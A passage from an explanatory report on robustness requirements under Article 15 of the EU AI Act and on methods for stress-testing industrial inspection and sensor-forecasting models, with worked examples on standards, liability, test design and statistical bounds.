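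The first difficulty Nolte and colleagues identify is the boundary between robustness and cybersecurity. The AI Act treats accidental causes of failure as a matter of robustness and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 includes accidents in its definition of a cyber threat. A certificate under the 2019 law can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act, so it is unclear which definition applies. The cause may also be hard to establish. An engineer who finds a series of overexposed images, for example, may not know whether a lamp was faulty or someone pointed a laser at the lens.

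The gap between the systems that the law regulates and the models that most research deals with causes a different problem. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. A calculation with the parts camera shows why the combining matters. Suppose the trigger photographs 99% of parts, the model recognises 98% of the defective parts in the photographs, and the arm removes 99.5% of those. If these failures are independent, the system removes

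0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 96.5%

of defective parts. Every component would pass a 97% limit, and the system fails it. The calculation also breaks down if one cause, such as vibration, upsets the trigger and blurs the images at the same time.

The argument for separate assessment rests largely on paragraph 5, which names individual targets such as training data and the model. The argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for robustness, where the Act expressly allows a backup to make up for a weak component.

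The Act lets providers choose their accuracy metric, which is a problem because engineers commonly measure robustness as a drop in accuracy. In the earlier example of the new metal supplier, the camera's detection rate fell by 13 percentage points but its overall accuracy fell by only 0.13. A provider could truthfully report only the second figure and make the system look a hundred times more robust. Nolte and colleagues point to research on "fairness hacking", the choice of metrics that make a model look fair. Providers face the same temptation to choose accuracy metrics that make a system look robust.

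The last problem is that the Act does not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". Researchers often measure fluctuation by the variance of a metric over time, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistency. Low variance alone would be a poor legal test. A camera that detects 90% of defects in each of four quarters has a variance of zero, while one that improves from 94% to 95%, 97% and 98% has a variance of 2.5, although it is better in every quarter. A usable rule would also need to set a minimum level of performance.

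Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle most of these points, including how to choose the metric and how much variation is acceptable. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 15. It is doubtful that one general standard can be precise enough for every use, as *Lost in Vagueness* argues, and there is not yet a robustness standard to assess.

### A robustness standard without a draft

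A standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers, as the European Commission's request to the standards bodies confirms. A standard on record-keeping therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. Accuracy and robustness are separate items in the Commission's list, numbers 6 and 7, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*.

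The European committee for AI standards, JTC 21, at first planned to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists the project's start date as 15 May 2025. An older overview from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, shows that Part 1 was then supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight.

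The committee later split those three subjects into Parts 1, 2 and 3. The July list of main European projects in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) did not include robustness. According to DIN, new projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, began on 4 August 2026. The future German edition of Part 5 has the number DIN EN 18229-5, but DIN's project page listed no draft when the project opened.

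The renumbering has left the draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, with the old title "Accuracy and robustness" and an abstract that describes a document on transparency. Anyone who orders it from DIN for robustness tests probably won't find them.

Part 5 is still far from citation, and the remaining steps include comments and a vote by national bodies. The Commission also checks each of these standards before the public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A robustness project that started in August 2026 can hardly meet that target.

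The quality management standard EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to appear, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports. The standards bodies adopted the completed text on 12 July 2026, but the final step, its citation, only took effect three months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

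For now, a provider can rely on EN 18286 for quality management. For cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) went out for comment in May, but it is still a draft and so carries no presumption of conformity. Under the Omnibus, however, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

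Robustness has no such shortcut. A provider can use ISO/IEC 24029 or DIN SPEC 92001-2 to show that it followed recognised methods, but it must still justify its choice of disturbances, thresholds and tests. A sensible outline for that justification is the three-part scheme of what must stay stable, against what, and where.

The gap also affects who assesses a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Unless either covers robustness in time, these manufacturers will have to pay an outside body to assess their products.

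### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment bodies. For the uses in Annex III, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Once the rules apply, a provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

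Systems that are already on the market by then escape the new duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the sale of a single unit before the deadline is enough. Suppose a firm sells the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027. It may go on selling the same version for years without complying with Article 15. (If public authorities are the intended users, the provider and the authorities have until 2 August 2030.)

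Software that never changes keeps the exemption, but it is also the most exposed to drift, because nobody retrains it as applications and jobs change. The Omnibus does not settle whether routine retraining on new data, with everything else the same, is a significant change of design, so a cautious provider may put off a useful update for fear of losing the exemption.

Providers of AI in products such as medical devices may now test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, which the Act previously allowed only for Annex III uses. This should make it easier to find disturbances that nobody thought to simulate, provided that firms use the extra time for such tests.

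### Machines get their own rules

The most important change in the Omnibus for German mechanical engineering is that the EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars, lawmakers instead write corresponding requirements into the sector's own law.

The Commission's bill would have amended only the AI Act and the aviation regulation, judging by its title as cited in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text Parliament adopted on 16 June also amends the Machinery Regulation. Disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that observers had expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

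A safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, describes this as an exclusion from the AI Act's technical obligations. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for such systems to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Article 15, the other requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

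The argument for the move is that a machine maker will deal with one law, one assessment and one authority. The maker of a robot already has to analyse what happens when a sensor fails, and a second analysis under another law might add paperwork without making the robot safer. The argument against it is that Parliament and the member states agreed the wording of Article 15, whereas the Commission will draft the machinery version and can "reflect" a requirement without copying it. Nobody yet knows whether machines will have to be "as resilient as possible". To achieve the consistent level of protection that the Omnibus requires, the Commission would be wise to keep the original wording and concentrate on explaining it.

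Until machinery standards for AI exist, a maker can use cited AI Act standards to gain the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation too. Machine makers are therefore waiting for EN 18229-5 like everyone else.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (consolidated version, 2026), imposes its own duties before then. It replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Control systems must withstand operating stresses and outside influences, including foreseeable attempts at sabotage, and a fault in their hardware or logic must not create a hazard. If a safety function learns, it may not change beyond the limits the manufacturer set in the risk assessment. These general rules already cover much of robustness under another name, and for a year and a half they will apply without the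 AI-specific additions.

### Who supervises whom in Germany

Under the German implementing act (KI-MIG), the authorities for Section A products enforce the AI Act itself, while the machinery authorities apply machinery law. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt text, the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health provides specialist knowledge for the surveillance of AI in machines. German authorities also inform the Commission and other countries through the institute about AI systems that break the rules across borders.

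The Bundesnetzagentur supervises most Annex III uses in private industry, but two authorities may supervise the same bank. BaFin supervises software that scores borrowers, while the Bundesnetzagentur presumably supervises software that screens the bank's job applicants, because that software has no direct connection with regulated financial business. If a public body of a federal state uses the software, state law determines the authority.

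The act also creates an independent three-member chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for sensitive state uses such as policing, border control and justice. Few manufacturers will deal with this chamber. A worker or customer who suspects a breach can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards complaints to the right authority.

### Liability and drug manufacturing

The manufacturer of a system outside the high-risk class can still owe large damages if the system fails. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and Germany has until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if it was not at fault, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

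Several of the directive's provisions are relevant to robustness, though it doesn't use the term. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale. If the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. Once Article 15 applies, a missing robustness test could therefore count against a provider first with the authority and then in court. Courts can also order firms to disclose evidence, which makes the records of a failed test run useful to an injured person.

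The directive does not cover the losses from most of the parts camera's mistakes. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes or the cost of re-sorting a bad delivery. If a defective bracket passes inspection, then breaks and injures a driver, its manufacturer may be liable whether a camera or a person inspected it. Contracts between the plant, its customer and the camera's maker still govern their commercial losses.

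A draft rule for drug manufacturing is more specific. In July 2025 the Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules, which set quality standards for making medicines. The draft covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that no longer learn in use and always return the same output for the same input. It would exclude large language models and other generative AI from these applications.

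Article 15 gives no reference point for acceptable performance, but the draft annex requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. If trained inspectors find 94% of the contaminated vials in a test set, a camera that replaces them must also find at least 94%. The manufacturer has to know how well its inspectors perform, which plants may not have measured carefully, but lawmakers don't have to choose a number. The rule's weakness is that it sets a low standard when the old process was poor.

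The draft also calls for test data that cover common and rare variations, and for checks during operation on whether the inputs still resemble those the model was tested for. When the model's confidence in a result is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it output "undecided" instead of that result. A maker of car parts has no duty to follow any of this but could reasonably adopt it.

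### A parts camera, a machine guard and an applicant filter

The table applies these rules to three systems. The machine guard is a camera with a trained model that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close.

| | Parts camera | Machine guard | Applicant filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Source of the robustness duty | Contract and company rules | Machinery Regulation | Article 15 of the AI Act |
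| Applies from | Date in the contract | 20 January 2027; AI-specific additions by 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Supervisor | None for robustness | Machinery authorities | Bundesnetzagentur, for most private employers |

The parts camera looks like the quality control that lawmakers wanted to exclude. This is less certain if the brackets hold a brake line, because a missed crack could injure someone and the exclusion covers only non-safety aspects of quality control. Even so, the camera would be high-risk only if it were a product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. A sorting station on a conveyor belt normally doesn't need that assessment, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply, whatever the VDA guide says about lower risk classes. That could change if the plant also used the camera to rate its workers' performance, which is an employment use under Annex III.

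The machine guard is clearly a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injuries. Whether it is high-risk depends on whether it needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A guard that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this description. If the maker trained the model once and then froze it, one can argue either that its behaviour no longer evolves, or that it evolved during training and is hard to check for that reason. The second reading is safer for the maker. Under the first, the AI-specific requirements of 2028 might not apply to the guard either, even though a frozen model can misjudge a worker in an unfamiliar jacket just as a learning one can. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises,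 appeared before the Omnibus became law, so firms should check any answer there against the new definitions.

The applicant filter is the simplest to classify, though it may be the hardest to test. Annex III explicitly lists recruitment, and software that analyses people's careers to rank them will usually involve profiling, which rules out the exception for low-risk tasks. The provider may assess the system without an outside body, because among Annex III uses only biometric systems currently require one.

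The technical documentation for CV-filtering software must state its accuracy for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used, as well as its overall accuracy. Suppose the filter recognises 90% of suitable applicants whose CVs follow the German format, but only 70% of those whose CVs follow the French one. If one suitable applicant in 20 uses the French format, the overall rate is 89%, and a provider who measured only that rate would see almost nothing wrong. Wrongly rejected applicants rarely complain to the firm, so the provider has to test for this failure before selling the software.

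## Testing for failures under changed conditions

The provider of the CV filter can find the performance gap between German and French formats by measuring each separately. The parts camera also needs other tests, because some changes that will affect it, such as a lamp failing next winter, haven't happened yet. Engineers can choose among several tests, which differ in cost and in the failures they miss.

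### Holding back a batch, a month or a type of part

The easiest stress test to set up divides the existing data differently. Engineers usually assign images to the training or test data at random. Both sets then contain images from the same days, machines and batches, and sometimes of the same part, so the test involves almost no distribution shift. To make the test harder, engineers hold back a whole group, such as the latest month, one material batch or everything from one machine. They train the model on the rest and test it on that group. They then repeat this with other groups, since any single group may happen to be easy.

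Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, measured how much the division matters. They photographed 46 used parts from a BMW and a Mini gearbox and labelled 15,588 image sections as acceptable or defective, as an inspector would when deciding which worn parts are fit for reuse. They compared several neural networks by F1-score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged images that really are defective. With a random division, every fully trained network averaged above 96%. When the researchers held back a whole category of parts, such as all the synchroniser rings, the averages were between 63% and 71%. A model that rejected every image in the collection would score about 64%. (The comparison is rough, because the share of defective images differs between categories.)

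One likely reason networks do worse on unseen categories of part is that most categories contain either mostly acceptable or mostly defective parts. When images are divided at random between training and testing, a network can score well by recognising the category instead of the wear, which doesn't help with a category it has never seen. Bauer and colleagues changed the training so that the network represented images with the same verdict more similarly, whatever part they showed. This raised one network's average score on unseen categories from about 71% to 76%, but most of the gain came from a single category, and scores on two others fell slightly.

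Testing on held-out images can't reveal the effect of a change that never occurred while the plant was collecting them. If the station has always used the same type of lamp, no split of its images will show how another type would affect the system.

### Cans, wall plugs and the average

Scoring subgroups separately takes even less effort, provided the plant has recorded which batch, machine or shift each part came from. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), from the Munich machine-vision company MVTec, presents more than 8,000 photographs of eight kinds of object, some taken under changed lighting. The collection is for anomaly detection, in which a model is trained only on images of good parts and then flags whatever looks different.

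*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) tests a method from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB on these images, first under the lighting used in training and then under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting. The scores compare the area the method marked as defective with the true defect, pixel by pixel.

| Object | F1-score, training lighting | F1-score, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
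| Can | 11.59% | 0.38% |
| Wall plugs | 26.43% | 18.38% |
| Fabric | 88.47% | 86.14% |
| Walnuts | 70.88% | 68.84% |
| Vial | 64.37% | 63.52% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.03% | 67.75% |
| Sheet metal | 55.74% | 55.47% |
| Rice | 73.83% | 74.32% |
| Mean | 57.42% | 54.35% |

The mean fell by only three points, and the cans and wall plugs account for more than three quarters of that drop. Under the unfamiliar lighting, the method went from weak to useless on the cans, which have very fine scratches, but did no worse on rice. The mean is therefore of very little use to someone who wants to inspect cans.

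Results for small subgroups can also be unreliable. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) breaks down results on the same collection by lighting condition. Under one changed condition, one version of the model lost 1.7 points at telling good images from defective ones and 9.3 points at locating the defects, while another version lost 5.1 and 4.3 points. Which version looks more robust therefore depends on the measure. But each combination of object and lighting contained only 4 to 12 images of good parts, so individual differences may well be due to chance.

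Suppose the parts camera has a true detection rate of 97% in each of ten subgroups, and the engineers test 20 defective parts from each. The probability that at least one subgroup shows a detection rate of 90% or less is about 72%. A team that retrains the model whenever a subgroup looks bad will often be reacting to chance variation, so it should first retest the subgroup with new parts. Subgroup scoring also cannot expose a weakness linked to a property nobody recorded, such as which rolling oil the mill used.

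### Replaying real changes

MVTec's mixed-lighting images show the same scenes as its images with the training lighting. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical assessment calls two inputs that differ only in the disturbance a minimal pair. If the score drops between them, the lighting must be the cause. A comparison between two separate collections can't isolate the cause in this way. For example, the older method PatchCore scores 92.7% at locating defects in MVTec's first collection and 53.8% in the second. *SPARC* (2026) points out that such a gap combines the effects of changed conditions with those of new objects, new defects and a generally harder task.

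*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya et al., 2025) reports on a competition that used these images. The winning method lost 4.4% of its F1-score under mixed lighting, while MSFlow, an older method, lost 58.7%. MSFlow had been the best of the older methods under the training lighting, so anyone who had chosen among them by the ordinary test would have picked the one that lost the most. PatchCore lost only 8%, slightly less than the competition's runner-up, but it is close to a real example of the perfectly stable camera that finds no defects. Its score fell from 3.7% to 3.4%, while the runner-up's fell from 51.0% to 46.5%.

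The organisers also made it hard to tune a method to the test. Entrants never saw the correct answers and could submit only two sets of results a week. A plant can do something similar by having someone outside the development team keep the correct answers. Thresholds should also be set without those answers. Roming and colleagues note that an earlier version of their method used the test answers to set its thresholds, which a plant couldn't do for a new product. They now set them using only images of good parts.

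The plant can build its own collection by saving images from bad days, such as when the lens was smeared or a customer complained, and run every new version of the model on them. The ISO/IEC draft recommends such a check even when engineers only move a model to different hardware, because less precise arithmetic can change its outputs. For weld inspection, Bauer, Trattnig and Vieltorf (2025), in *Handling data drift in deep learning-based quality monitoring*, assembled two collections with realistic drift from friction stir welding, which joins metal with a rotating tool. They found that transformers, a newer type of network, performed better under the drift. Larger transformers had no such advantage in the gearbox study, so a plant can't choose a type of network by reputation alone.

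The main weakness of replaying old cases is that the archive contains only the failures somebody noticed. If the camera passed a cracked bracket and the customer never complained, the bracket's image is filed with those of good parts. The archive also no longer works as a test once engineers train on it, so they should keep part of it out of training.

### Dimming the image step by step

Simulation lets engineers test a condition before it occurs. They take images with known verdicts, apply a fault such as blur or dim light, and measure the detection rate at several severities, since a test at one severity would produce only a pass or a fail. For the parts camera, the rate might be 97% at 80% of normal brightness, 95% at 60% and 70% at 40%. The plant would then know to replace the lamp well before it has lost half its light.

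*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) uses this design. Its test multiplies every pixel value by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, and separately shrinks the image by 5%, 10% or 15% to imitate a camera that has moved. It doesn't enlarge the image, because that could cut off a component at the edge, and a missing component is a real defect. Any simulated fault needs the same precaution, because the stored verdict is useful only if it is still correct for the altered image.

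Multiplying pixel values is also a crude imitation of a failing lamp, because a real camera produces more noise in dim light and a lamp that fails on one side casts shadows. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) allows a rough comparison between simulated and real changes. In one experiment, each test image received one or two random faults, such as blur, noise or brightness scaled to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. In the other, the images came from AeBAD, a collection whose makers physically changed the background, lighting and camera angle.

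The measure is the probability that a method gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random good one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Under the simulated faults, reverse distillation fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, the worst result of the six methods tested. Under the real changes, it fell only from 80.7% to 77.0%, the second-best. A plant that had relied on the simulation would have rejected reverse distillation. The two experiments used different objects, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the difference, but it was evidently much harsher than the real changes in AeBAD.

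A simulated test can also be too easy if it repeats the changes used in training. Roming and colleagues randomly varied the brightness of their training images between 80% and 120%. This is a sensible way to make a model more robust, but a later test at 80% brightness would mostly show that the model can handle a change it was trained on. The test should include faults that the training did not.

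### Synthetic images

Engineers can also construct artificial test images. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) keeps the objects from MVTec's first collection and replaces their backgrounds with random textures. Common inspection methods lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points on these images, and their ranking sometimes changed. The results show that some methods depend heavily on a clean background, which is a risk in a plant because conveyor belts can get dirty. The figures don't predict performance in the plant, however, because most of these textures will never appear on a belt.

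Rendering an image from a part's design data offers more control. The engineers could draw blisters on a bracket before the coating process has ever produced any, and test whether the camera sends the bracket to an inspector. But the drawn blisters would look the way the engineers imagine them, and the camera might react to traces of the drawing software instead of the blisters. In their gearbox study, Bauer and colleagues mention an inspection method for starter motors that has given promising results on synthetic images but that nobody has yet applied in realistic conditions. A good result on rendered parts is weak evidence until someone compares them with at least a few real ones.

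### Ten sensor faults and nine kinds of network

Process plants mostly work with sensor readings rather than images. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a stress test for models that forecast such readings. The researchers, from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, used six data sets, including readings from a scaled-down water treatment plant and from the water supply of a German state. They trained more than 10,000 models of nine kinds to predict the next 30 time steps from the previous 90.

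They divided each data set by time, with 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the test, and left out a stretch equal to 1% of the data at each boundary. Without such a gap, the test could begin seconds after the training data end, with almost identical readings. Then they disturbed a tenth of the sensors in the test data. The ten faults were:

- a constant offset, a fading signal, added noise and a single extreme spike
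- a sensor that sticks at one value, and a stretch of missing data
- sampling that is temporarily too fast or too slow
- a switch or valve sensor that reports an impossible state or flickers between two valid ones.

The severity s of each fault rises from 0, which leaves the data unchanged, to 1, the worst level the researchers considered realistic. At each severity they calculate

relative performance = error on the original data / error on the disturbed data

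Suppose a model's error is 0.20 on the original data, 0.25 at half severity and 0.40 at full severity. Its relative performance is 1, then 0.8, then 0.5. The score for this fault is the area under the curve from s = 0 to s = 1, which is 0.775 if straight lines connect the three points. The overall robustness score is the product of the scores for all the faults:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × R₁₀

Windmann and colleagues chose the product because an average would dilute a complete failure on one fault, and the minimum would ignore moderate losses on the others. But a model that scores 0.95 on each of ten faults gets an R of 0.60, and so does one that scores 1 on nine faults and 0.60 on the tenth, although an operator would want to handle the two very differently. R also tends to shrink as the list of faults grows, so scores are comparable only between tests that use the same list.

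The table gives average results for five of the nine kinds of model. The error is the mean squared error on standardised data.

| Model | Error on undisturbed test data | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear (simple linear model) | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Transformer | 0.358 | 0.475 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.462 | 0.595 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.502 | 0.641 |
| Mamba (state-space model) | 0.718 | 0.519 |

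DLinear made the most accurate forecasts but had the lowest robustness score of the nine models. The LSTM, a network that passes a memory from each time step to the next, had the highest. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks rely more on the latest readings, so faults in earlier ones matter less. The scores varied greatly between data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the LSTM and 0.25 for DLinear, so the ranking may differ on a plant's own data.

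The LSTM's better score also doesn't make it the better choice when sensors fail, because the score measures only how much each model's error grows relative to its own error on undisturbed data. If DLinear's losses were spread evenly over the ten faults, each fault would raise its error by about 14%, to roughly 0.29, which is still far below the LSTM's error on undisturbed data. If a single fault caused the whole loss, it would raise DLinear's error to about 0.94, and the LSTM would be clearly better. The actual losses probably fall between these two cases, since most faults had moderate effects and missing data had the worst. A plant choosing between the models should compare their actual errors under each fault it expects.

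In the severity curves for the missing-data test, removing more readings sometimes improved the forecast, which Windmann and colleagues attribute to the regular cycles in the data. Testing only the highest severity can therefore miss a failure at a lower one.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

A plant that has run all these tests still needs to record them in a form that a colleague or auditor can check. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Helmut Schmidt University, Siemens and Fraunhofer IOSB, proposes a format for models that work with sensor data over time. They argue that laws and standards require robustness without naming tests, while existing documentation templates list what to record but not how to measure it.

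The card has five sections:

- General information identifies the model, its version, its provider and the data set.
- Intended use states what the model is for and what it is not for.
- Data covers the origin and quality of the data, and the operating conditions.
- Evaluation contains the performance figures, uncertainty estimates and stress tests.
- Limitations lists known weaknesses, such as conditions that the team could only simulate.

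To fill in the card, the team first divides the data by time or by batch. It then defines the operating conditions, either by setting a range for each sensor or by estimating from the training data which readings are common or rare. Next, it lists the stress tests in a scenario catalogue. Windmann and colleagues prefer real cases, such as a particular batch, machine or operating mode, and recommend simulated faults where real near-failures are scarce.

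For each scenario, the team calculates how far the data depart from the training data. The card suggests two measures for this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the two datasets in the share of readings below a given value. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the vessel temperatures in the training data are spread evenly between 24 and 26 °C, and those in a scenario between 25 and 27 °C, the first distance is 0.5 and the second is 1 °C. For scenarios between 30 and 32 °C and between 40 and 42 °C, the Wasserstein distance is 6 °C and 16 °C respectively, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1 for both because it can't exceed 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

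A large distance doesn't always mean a large error, because the model may hardly use that sensor. If the team compares one sensor at a time, it can also overlook an unusual combination of normal readings, such as high pressure at low temperature. The team therefore also has to measure performance in every scenario and compare it with the result of the ordinary test. For simulated faults, it plots performance against severity, as in the Hamburg benchmark. It then identifies the weakest scenarios and decides whether to improve the model, monitor the condition or accept the risk.

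The published example is a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from other readings because measuring it directly is slow or expensive. This one is an LSTM that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation vessel, which could reduce the number of laboratory samples. The data come from IndPenSim, a simulated fermentation, and the stress tests add noise, remove channels and introduce other faults. According to the card's limitations section, the catalogue omits long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults and feed disturbances, and the model must not be used in production.

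The example shows that a team can fill in the card, but not that the card would have predicted the failures of a real vessel. Windmann and colleagues report that most of the effort went into organising the data and scenarios, and that software could then generate the card almost automatically. The same would probably hold in a plant, except that real records are messier than simulated ones.

The card is limited as legal evidence because it describes only the model and leaves out the rest of the system, including the hardware and the user instructions. Windmann and colleagues say that it isn't sufficient by itself for a high-risk system. They also consider soft sensors that inform drug manufacturing very likely to be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which is doubtful because Annex III has no heading for drug manufacturing. The draft Annex 22 to the manufacturing practice rules, which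 they also cite, is more relevant.

### 299 parts without a miss

Suppose the parts camera passes a test without missing a single defect. How low its true miss rate must be depends on the number of defective parts in the test. If the miss rate is p and the parts are independent of one another, the probability of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

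(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, rounded up. If the camera misses none, a bound of 1% requires 299 defective parts and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. The plant in the example would need three days to collect 299 defective parts and a month to collect 2,995. A plant with one defective part a day would need more than eight years to collect 2,995. If the camera misses one part, a 1% bound requires 473 defective parts instead of 299.

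The calculation assumes that the team runs the test once. A camera with a miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all 299 defective parts in a test. If the team keeps adjusting the camera without improving it, and tests it ten times on fresh parts, the chance of at least one test with no misses is about 40%. The report therefore has to include the results of all ten tests.

It is just as easy to test on photographs that are not independent. The plan with 16 runs used 3,200 photographs of defective parts, which gives a bound of 3/3,200, or less than 0.1%. But those photographs showed 800 parts, four times each, and if the camera finds a deep scratch in one photograph, it will probably find it in the other three. Counting parts instead of photographs gives a more cautious bound of about 0.4%. The gearbox collection is a more extreme case, with 15,588 images of only 46 parts.

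Even a correct bound on the miss rate applies only to parts like those in the test. If the mix of defects changes, but no kind of defective part becomes more than k times as common as in the test, the new miss rate is at most k times the old one. For example, if large burrs go from 2% of defects to 10%, and no other kind grows by a larger factor, k is 5 and a bound of 1% becomes 5%.

There is no such k for blisters, because none occurred in the test. If they make up 5% of defects and the camera misses them all, the overall miss rate can be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Testing 2,995 of the old parts instead of 299 would lower that figure only to 5.1%. For this kind of risk, testing a few dozen parts with new kinds of defects is more useful than testing thousands more scratched parts.

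### What a proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those that nobody has tested. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series surveys methods for assessing robustness, Part 2 deals with proofs, and Part 3 deals with statistical tests. ISO/IEC (2023) published Part 2 as a full standard. Part 3 is still a draft, and its latest round of voting had closed by 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project listing.

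The draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC (2022), describes three steps. Engineers express the network as a mathematical model, state the requirement as a formula, and run a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A toy model can illustrate each outcome. It takes two brightness values, a at a suspected scratch and b beside it, and flags the part if 2a − b is above zero. In one photograph, a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, so 2a − b is 0.7 and the model flags the part.

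If dirt can change each value by up to 0.2, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the model flags the part for every combination of changes, and this one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If dirt can change each value by up to 0.3, the result can fall to 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2. The values a = 0.3 and b = 0.8 are then a counterexample.

The inconclusive outcome occurs because a real network chains together many such steps. For example, if two intermediate values both equal a, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1, the result is always 0.1. A method that tracks only the range of each value gives a range of −0.9 to 1.1, so it can't show that the result is always positive. More exact methods avoid this problem, but they need more computing time, which limits them to smaller networks.

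Most proofs are also local, meaning that they cover variations of one particular input. In the draft's example, the network should still recognise a car in a photograph after any rotation of up to five degrees. The proof doesn't cover other photographs. Global proofs cover all possible inputs, but engineers can state them sensibly only where each input has its own meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft, where the network receives distance and speed. These inputs have obvious limits, unlike a single pixel in an image of a bracket.

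ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2 argues for proofs because a network may work on one input and fail on another that differs only slightly. Nobody can test every input, so good test results may not hold for untested ones. Only a proof can rule out a failure between two tested points. Proofs matter most where a single failure is intolerable or where an attacker will look for one.

The Robustness Card rests on the opposite judgement. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 24029-2 and similar standards often emphasise worst-case guarantees, which do not fit typical industrial uses and often fail to show which real disturbances a model can tolerate. This is largely right for cameras. An oil film changes thousands of pixels in a pattern that is hard to write as a formula, and a proof that covers changes of up to 1% in every pixel does little to show whether a model can tolerate the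 film. The objection is weaker for sensor data, which the card is meant for. The error of a temperature sensor that reads up to half a degree too high is easy to write as a range. A proof that this error moves the penicillin forecast by less than a stated amount would be useful to an operator, though it wouldn't show that the original forecast was right.

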